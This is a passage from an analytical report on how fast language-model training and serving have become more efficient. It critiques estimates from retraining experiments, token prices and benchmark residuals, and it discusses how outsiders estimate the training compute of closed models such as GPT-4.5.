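where L is the prediction error, C is now training compute, and 1.9 is the irreducible part of the error. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067), or roughly C^1.33. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33, so it doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. This is the pattern behind the 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages mentioned earlier.

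Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a leading training run in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360×. Because separate gains multiply, this table shows each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
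| Innovations whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

That is 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.8× a year that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They suggest several causes for the remaining 6.5× gap, including data selection and many small innovations that they did not test.

The 3,360× total is much less certain than its precision suggests. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve is extrapolated over five more orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction, while still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The published figure has also changed, from more than 20,000× for about 10²³ FLOP in an earlier version of the paper to 6,930× in the current abstract. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, since it held in every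 variation the researchers tried.

### What a small test can miss

Efficiency gains depend on scale, which is a serious problem for anyone who can run only small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type from 2017. Most academic groups work at roughly that scale, while the leading labs train models with perhaps a billion times as much compute. The paper estimates that a decade of better methods improved efficiency by thousands of times at the frontier but by only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32× expected over the same period from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

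An outsider who hears that a lab has adopted some technique may test it on a small model, measure a 1.2× efficiency gain, and dismiss it. At the lab's scale, the gain could be 5×, or there could be none, and the outsider can't tell which from a test at a single small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helped with small amounts of compute but helped less and less as compute grew. Even several small tests help only if the trend holds up to the lab's much larger scale.

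A large lab is better placed to discover efficiency improvements, as well as to use them. It can test an idea at a scale where the benefit is large enough to distinguish from noise, and it can find ideas that help large models but look harmful in small ones. Published research therefore probably underrepresents the improvements that matter most at the frontier, even if no lab keeps anything secret.

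Scale also affects measured rates of efficiency improvement. Chinchilla's rule was a one-time correction, but the compute it saves grows with scale. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the rule saves a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 7 at 10²³ and about 46 at 10²⁵. An analyst who compares new models with ones trained by the older rule will therefore see efficiency rise every year as training runs grow, even if nobody has found a further improvement. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which a series of ever larger models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but has a constant 2× advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

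Forethought used the earlier version's figures to calculate how fast efficiency improves for a developer whose compute stays the same. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for a developer whose training runs grew with the frontier, but only every 13 months for one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the improvement at that fixed size still comes from the Transformer, so a developer that already used Transformers would have seen much less improvement.

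The retraining study probably understates the role of scale because it credits mixture-of-experts designs with a flat 2× efficiency gain. Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. They differ widely on the size of the gain, but both suggest that 2× is too low for large models.

### Better data or better models

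*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes no experiments on data, which may be the largest source of progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that labs in 2022 to 2024 largely scaled up models and data while architecture changed little. He sees signs that the algorithms themselves have begun to matter more since then, including new optimizers and DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others.

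Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much compute newer data and newer model recipes each save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text, and trained combinations of the two at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error depends on the text. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

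These gains would multiply to 44×. But when Patel and Han changed both data and models at once, they measured 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over the six years. Improvements in data and models seem to overlap, much as the separate architectural changes did.

Patel and Han's figure is the lowest of the recent estimates, and they give good reasons for not applying it to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so careful selection of training text helps them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to models also helped keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't benefit small runs. Most of the text collections they tested are selections from Common Crawl. The collections contain none of the text that labs commission from experts, and they did not test synthetic data.

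Outsiders know least about labs' data, which may be the main source of efficiency. Retraining is a good way to estimate what a competent outsider could achieve, but it can measure only published recipes and public text, so it misses the effects of a lab's secret methods and private data.

### The falling price of a fixed performance

Prices are public even for closed models, so estimates based on price can include developers that publish nothing else. Epoch AI chose performance levels on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and tracked the cheapest model that reached each level over time. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, counting input and output together. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. In a fitted trend, the price of reaching GPT-4's level fell 40× a year. Across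 all levels, the rate ranged from 9× to 900× a year.

The top of the range is weak evidence. Going by the fitted prices in Epoch AI's table, it comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, with a trend line fitted to four models released between May and December 2024. The last of them is again Phi 4, part of a series known for heavy use of synthetic training data. Extending a seven-month fall in price to a full year can give an enormous number that is a poor guide to the long-run rate.

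Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a more careful estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token, because recent models generate much more text before they answer. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, covered many more models, and kept only those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these models, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7 a year, but its uncertainty interval includes no decline.

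To isolate technical progress, the researchers removed two other causes. Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost, and they therefore looked at open-weight models alone. These fell 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× on mathematics. They then divided by 1.43 for cheaper hardware, which left 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90 percent intervals from roughly 1.4× to 8×. (The source they cite for hardware describes a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar. That would mean dividing by 1.3 and would leave about 3.5×, a small difference beside those intervals.)

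The result of about 3× a year depends heavily on which models are included. Using all the open-weight models, instead of only those at the frontier of price and score, gives a price decline of 1.2× a year on the science questions, and no decline after adjusting for hardware. The researchers reasonably reply that developers often aim for something other than a cheap score on this benchmark, such as speed. The decline on the science questions also ranges from 1.7× a year for the lowest scores to 31× for the highest.

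The cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks, however, rose by 3× to 18× a year, because such models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagships. These declines are slower than the others partly because the models in each class also improve over time.

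Using only open-weight models to estimate progress removes the effect of profit margins, but it may also remove some of the gains from secret techniques, which outsiders most want to see. On mathematics, prices fell much faster for all models together than for open-weight ones. *The Price of Progress* treats that kind of difference as a sign that competition reduced margins. But a closed developer that had found an unpublished way to make its models cheaper would produce the same pattern. The open-weight trend can stand in for the closed one only if open models stay a constant distance behind the leading closed ones.

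Cheaper serving also doesn't necessarily mean more efficient training, because developers can use more training compute to reduce the compute needed per answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute per answer to about a tenth.

### Similar rates for different things

The estimates in the table below are all annual factors, but they do not measure the same quantity.

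| Method | What gets cheaper | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to 231 language models | Training to a given prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Fit to 38 joined benchmarks | Training to a given capability | To 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Retraining, extended to frontier scale | Training to a given prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Retraining at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Training to a given benchmark score | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
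| Token prices, no adjustment | Buying a token at a given score | To early 2025 | 40× (GPT-4's level in science) | 9–900× |
| Benchmark costs, open models, hardware removed | Running a model at a given score | 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.4–8× |

The ranges are also not comparable, because the narrowest, for small-scale retraining, covers only the error in that experiment and leaves out the much larger doubt about whether its result applies to big models.

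Three well-known estimates are close to each other. The 2024 fit gives a halving time of about 8 months, and *The Price of Progress* gives about 7½. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving by about 4× a year, which means a halving every 6 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that this agreement is a coincidence and that the three numbers reflect "totally different stories".

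On this account, the 8-month figure is mostly an artifact of larger training runs. Suppose the field adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of its training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as a result, the fit would record a tenfold improvement in methods even though the methods had not changed. The essay draws here on retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It estimates that the real gain since 2018 from better architectures, optimizers and similar changes, excluding the Transformer itself, is less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year.

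The essay explains Amodei's figure differently. At 4× a year, seven years of work on Transformers would have produced a gain of about 16,000×, which is not believable, according to the essay. It suggests that some improvements may be counted twice. For example, a lab might keep its chips 60 percent busy, buy more of them, see utilization drop to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then restore it to 60 percent through better engineering. That engineering is a 1.5× improvement, but an outsider who multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips will overstate the lab's effective compute, since utilization has only returned to its original level.

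The essay accepts the estimate of 3× a year from prices, but only as a measure of how efficiently models run. It attributes most of the price decline to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then pass performance thresholds that used to require a large model. If that is right, falling prices partly reflect money spent on training larger models, and would be poor evidence that training itself has become more efficient.

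As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The essay proposes that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from engineering for the particular setup. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100×, or 1.9× a year. The breakdown is a plausible guess and nobody has measured its parts, though Patel and Han later also found that data contributed more than models.

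The essay's author claims no experience in training language models. Comments on the first version led to changes, including an increase in the estimate for learning methods since the Transformer from 3–5× to 10×. Some commenters defended Amodei, suggesting that 4× describes current progress and that earlier progress was slower. The author doubts this and thinks Amodei's view must still imply at least 3,000× over seven years.

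Ho partly defends the faster rates. He accepts that scale and data explain much of the measured progress, but he isn't convinced that they explain all of it. Several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast improvement. Capabilities had also risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and an advantage that appears only as compute grows cannot explain that rise. He thinks better data is the likelier cause, which would still count as an efficiency gain by the definition used here.

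Tadepalli, by contrast, treats the similar rates for training and for running models as confirmation of each other. In his October 2026 paper, the newest attempt to combine the evidence, he gives half the weight to the 3.2× a year estimated from prices. He gives a sixth each to the 8.4-month halving time, an estimate for image recognition, and the part of the retraining result that does not depend on scale, which is only about 9 percent a year. The pooled rate is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

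The heavy weight on prices suits Tadepalli's purpose of forecasting how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips, but it is much less suitable for a question about training. Averaging only the two estimates for training language models in the same way lowers the rate to about 1.7× a year. Even that figure is partly arbitrary, because one estimate leaves out every gain that grows with scale and the other includes them all. A six-month lead in methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 at the pooled rate, 1.3 at the lower rate, and more than 3 if Ho's guess of 10× a year is right.

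## Performance left unexplained by estimated training compute

To compare developers' methods, analysts collect models whose training compute and test scores they know, fit a curve that predicts score from compute, and measure how far each model lies above or below it, a distance called the residual. If one developer's models are consistently above the curve, its methods may be better than average. A field-wide rate of progress does not show these differences between developers.

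A residual can be converted into an efficiency gain. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points to a score, and a model scores 4 points more than expected from its compute. Four points is half the gain from a tenfold increase, so a developer with average methods would have needed 10^(4/8), or about 3.2, times as much compute to match it.

The method needs a training compute figure for every model. Analysts have to estimate this figure for closed models, and any error in the estimate carries over into the apparent efficiency gain.

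### Estimating a closed model's compute

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a good example because outsiders have several kinds of evidence about it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and utilization is usually 30 to 50 percent. Multiplying the number of chips, training time, chip speed and utilization gives the bottom row.

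| | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 |

The bottom row overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because Epoch AI's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and the true values probably don't all sit at the same end. If the three errors are independent, and the utilization range is about as likely to contain the true value as the other two, the 80 percent range for the product is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is still 3.4 times the bottom, which is more than a year's progress in methods at Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5× per year. The number format is also uncertain. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so both ends of the range would double if OpenAI used it throughout.

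Utilization is probably the smallest of these problems. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that the share of peak speed achieved in large training runs has barely changed, by about 2× at most.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI based its range partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts get a chip count from such images. AI data centers give off so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside, where analysts can count the units and measure the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. They use the cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers draw, then divide by the power per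 chip, including its share of the server and network. For the first building at Goodyear, 40 megawatts and 29,000 H100s come to about 1,400 watts per chip, twice what the chip itself draws.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, but larger errors do happen. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

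A later estimate of Goodyear's computing capacity does not fit the earlier range for GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, lists the site's capacity as equivalent to 29,000 H100s until January 2025, when a second building doubled it. Epoch AI thought the training run had probably lasted from May to September 2024. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 29,000 H100s would have performed only 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 to 165 days.

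OpenAI may have used other sites as well. According to the web page *GPT 4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that OpenAI could not have trained the model on the same software as GPT-4 because the training had to run across several clusters. If other sites were involved, even a perfect count at Goodyear would be too low. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is using a site. It lists OpenAI only as a likely user of Goodyear, and in May 2026 Microsoft indicated that it had trained its own model there.

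Analysts can also estimate training compute from spending. They divide the cost of a run by the hourly price of a chip, then multiply by the chip's speed and utilization. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range even though the developer had disclosed the cost fairly directly.

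A company's total spending is much less useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. By the same calculation, that would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 14 times the midpoint of the range for GPT-4.5. The figure is so much higher because most of the money went on experiments and other models. The newest figure is for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an upper limit on Anthropic's training spending in those three months, but it is probably far above the cost of any single run.

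For many closed models none of this evidence exists, so Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute that are at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Its list of the largest models includes estimates of this kind for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently comes from the same method. It is less than half the low end of the range estimated from chips and training time.

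### The "secret sauce" study

The largest application of the residual method to individual developers comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style test MMLU, and they calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted

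ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term captures progress that all developers share, in three periods of nine to twelve months each. The developer term is the "secret sauce", a constant advantage for each of ten major developers over a group of small ones. The model term is whatever remains.

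The fitted β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Shared progress between the first and last periods is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Oddly, all of it appears between the first and second periods.

Some companies train only large models, so compute and developer overlap, and the variation a regression attributes to each depends on which is added first. The researchers therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much of the variation in scores each one explains. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent, the developer 14 percent and shared progress about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45 percent. The developer's share varies with the sample,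 up to 34 percent.

After allowing for compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency for their developer and period are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a few of a company's models are a poor guide to how good its methods are. Part of the variation across the full sample probably comes from how the researchers built the sample. About 770 of the leaderboard entries descend from 211 base models, and a version fine-tuned for a particular purpose usually has the same compute figure as its parent.

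The next table shows the published developer effects as compute factors. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors, with β held at 0.79.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 41–92× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | 37–99× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.2–550× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 0.2–380× |
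| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | 2–22× |
| Google | 6× | 2–19× |
| Meta | 5× | 1–23× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.6–8× |

The study gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but it can't distinguish a fivefold disadvantage from a several-hundredfold advantage for the closed developers that people most want to know about.

Mertens and colleagues draw their main conclusion by comparing two top-scoring models, Llama 2 70B from the first period and GPT-4.5 from the last. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer from Meta to OpenAI +0.3, and effects particular to the two models −1.3. Greater compute therefore accounts for more than the whole gain. Compute's share of the level of performance, rather than of the gain, was 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, which is the source of the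 headline figure of 80 to 90 percent. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if that point is near 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, and a higher starting point would lower them.

Methods matter more away from the frontier. Among the major developers, the first model to pass 15 percent was Google's Flan UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less compute. Shared progress contributed +0.7 and the developer effect +0.8, which together offset the reduction in compute. When small developers are included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold.

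Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that secret methods mainly help developers make small models good. Their results for large models raise doubt about this. When they fitted only the half of the major developers' models trained with the most compute, which includes every OpenAI and Anthropic model in the data, β fell to 0.47. With a flatter curve, the same difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. OpenAI's advantage over Meta is 2.2× with the full-sample coefficients and about 31× with the large-model coefficients. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they give no reason to think that secret methods matter less for large models.

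The pattern differs somewhat in mathematics. On a set of difficult competition problems, shared progress is worth 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models is 186×. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a similar difference by fitting the upper edge of the scores that models reach at each level of pre-training compute. This edge has stayed in place over time on most tasks but has kept rising in mathematical reasoning.

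### Sixteen closed models

The compute figures for 16 of the 809 models, including GPT-4.5, are based on guesses about the models' size and training data. Mertens and colleagues took these guesses from the *Models Table*, a list of more than 800 models kept by the consultant Alan D. Thompson, who is not the Thompson who co-wrote the study. They knew of no other source for large closed models and acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain. According to the table's page, *Prescriptive Scaling* also relies on it, so the two studies may share some errors.

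Thompson (2026) bases his estimates on prices, test scores, the supply of chips, comparisons with open-weight models, and rumors and private information from labs. He usually starts by multiplying the number of parameters by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters to get the training data, then adjusts the result for whatever else he knows. This compounds errors in the parameter count. If a model is half the size he thinks, his first estimate of its tokens is also twice too high, and his compute estimate is four times too high. He says a listed size of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, which is a ninefold range in compute before any adjustment.

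The table also lists mixture-of-experts models by their total parameters, but the formula for training compute uses active parameters. Outsiders can check the figure for DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek published the model's details. It has about 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times as much, which is consistent with using the total parameter count. This mistake is probably a large part of why DeepSeek ranks last in efficiency among the major developers in the study.

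The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is nearly six times the highest value in the table of chips and time above, or almost three times if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic. It also exceeds what the calculation above allowed for OpenAI's entire research and development budget in 2024. If the researchers used the 4.5 trillion parameters in the *Models Table*, the figure implies about 150 trillion training tokens. Here too, the most likely error is the use of total parameters rather than active ones. The blogger lennxa, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes guesses from Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* of 5 to 7 trillion total parameters and about 600 billion active ones. Those guesses don't rest on leaks, but a tenfold ratio would bring the study's figure down to 4 × 10²⁶, within the range from chips and time.

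The main result changes considerably with the estimated compute of this one model. The table below shows the recalculated share of the performance gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that comes from compute, first using the slope for all models and then the slope for large models.

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Share of gain, β = 0.79 | Share of gain, β = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 115% | 68% |
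| Chips and time, middle of range | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 78% | 46% |
| Test scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 59% | 35% |

The lower rows are rough estimates. Overstated compute for the largest models flattens the fitted curve, so correcting the data would also raise β and restore some of the share of progress attributed to compute. Compute is probably still the largest single cause of progress at the frontier over this period, but the evidence doesn't support a share as high as 80 to 90 percent.

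Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 closed models and found that compute still dominated. This check is weakened by the lack of any data about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose methods are the most secret, and by its reliance on DeepSeek-V3 as the top model, whose compute figure is 19 times too high. The score rises from 30.2 to 73.2 percent, or by about 1.8 in log-odds, and Mertens and colleagues attribute +1.5 to compute. (The appendix gives the total as 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of the parts.) With the correct figure for DeepSeek-V3 and the same β, compute contributes only about +0.5, a little over a quarter of the gain. Most of the rise would then come from better methods rather than compute.

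### The circularity problem

Thompson estimates training compute partly from test scores, including scores on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues then use his estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores. If a closed model scores well because of a secret method, a compute estimate based on its scores will be too high, and the method's effect will disappear from the residual.

The invented model from the first section shows how much of an efficiency gain an estimate can miss. The model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the reference method would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same scores, so the true efficiency gain is fivefold. An analyst who doesn't know the training compute might estimate it from the scores, from other evidence, or by averaging those two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

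| How the analyst gets the compute | Compute (FLOP) | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count from active parameters and tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| Equal weight on that count and on scores | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 |
| Scores alone | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Total parameters in place of active ones | 12 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |

An analyst who gives scores half the weight when estimating training compute gets the square root of the true efficiency gain. The error in the last row, which is the one that occurred for DeepSeek-V3, is unrelated to circularity and makes a very efficient developer look worse than average.

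Epoch AI tested how well it could estimate training compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knew. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek had kept the true figure secret, an apparent 4.6-fold efficiency gain would have been mistaken for extra compute. For Llama 3 405B, the estimate was too low, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. This is accurate enough for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to find models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a 2.2-fold error is about as large as many of the efficiency gains that analysts hope to detect.

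All the models in that test came from developers that disclose their compute. The error could easily be larger for closed models if their developers keep secret the methods that make them unusual. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores. The model came out later than those Epoch had estimated that way, and Epoch reasoned that better methods would make the result too high.

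Measuring efficiency gains without circular reasoning requires a compute estimate that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores suggest 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Amodei's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars suggests about 2 × 10²⁵ if the cost was $30 million. The ratio would be an efficiency gain of 1.7 over models like Llama 3, but a cost of $50 million would eliminate that gain.

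For GPT-4.5, the middle estimate of training compute based on chips and time is four times the estimate based on benchmark scores. This would make OpenAI's methods only a quarter as efficient as those of the reference models, which is hard to believe of a leading lab. More likely, benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute at this scale. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the curves have to be extrapolated well beyond the data, and the best models already get close to full marks on older benchmarks.

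OpenAI did better in a comparison of score gains rather than absolute scores. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to measure how much scores rise with pre-training compute. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to change. tmychow then predicted GPT-4.5's scores from GPT-4's, assuming ten times the compute, and found that the actual scores matched or exceeded the predictions. The tenfold figure is an estimate. If GPT-4.5 used only five times the compute, the same scores would imply that OpenAI's methods had become roughly twice as efficient.

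### Other causes of a residual

Even if the compute figures were exact, the residual would reflect everything other than compute that affects scores, and a secret training method is only one possibility.

Better data is the most important of the other explanations. It counts as part of a developer's method under the definition used here, but it can come from money as well as ideas. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) distinguishes writing better filtering code, which resembles other research on algorithms, from paying people to produce training material. A company can accumulate purchased data much as it accumulates chips, and an employee couldn't give a competitor the same benefit by sharing a few ideas. Both kinds of improvement would show up in the developer term of the regression, but a rival with enough money could match the purchased data without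 learning anything secret.

Distillation probably explains some of the most striking numbers in the study. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller model on the original's outputs. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches this last stage, on about 94 billion tokens, and leaves out the 15-billion-parameter parent, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. With the parent included, Minitron needed nearly six times as much compute as Flan UL2, the model it appeared to beat with 50 times less compute. Nvidia could use the parent for other things, so counting all of its compute toward Minitron is harsh, but a developer without such a parent could not have trained Minitron with so little compute.

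Large models can also learn from data derived from smaller ones. Microsoft's *GPT-4.5 Preview* mentions new techniques for this in its description of GPT-4.5. Any estimate based on GPT-4.5's own training run leaves out the compute used to produce that data.

Reinforcement learning has since made it harder to explain performance by estimated training compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, so analysts could ignore the later stages. New techniques for training models to reason before they answer then cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matches the performance that once took $200 million of pre-training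 and the same amount of later training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate based on limited data and says it varies by benchmark.

A regression on pre-training compute would show that change as a tenfold residual. Part of this residual is a real improvement in method, which most of the leading labs had by 2025, so it would not have given any one of them a lasting advantage. Another part is compute the analyst didn't count. Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as GPT-4 did for pre-training. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which raises their scores without any change in training.

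Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. When those models were included, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but explained less. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the study's results may not apply to them.

A residual can also arise when a developer trains a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, to make it cheaper to run. Redwood Research thinks xAI did this with Grok 3, which appears to be much smaller than the best size for its training compute. That would put its scores below the curve even if xAI's methods were as good as anyone's. Redwood Research suspects that xAI's methods were also somewhat worse, and outsiders can't tell from the residual how much each factor contributed.

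The last possibility is training aimed at the tests. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, or by accident if the test questions are in the training data, and the higher score can be mistaken for more efficient training. The large differences in mathematics led Mertens and colleagues to suggest that some developers had targeted it. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this problem, as long as developers don't all target the same ones.

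A residual can also differ greatly between tests that nobody has gamed. On a test of factual accuracy, Microsoft reports 61.9 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38.4 percent for GPT-4o. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster". An outsider would infer from coding scores that Anthropic had a large advantage in method, but might infer a small one or none from a test of factual knowledge, where larger models tend to score higher.

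## Inferring model size from token prices and speed

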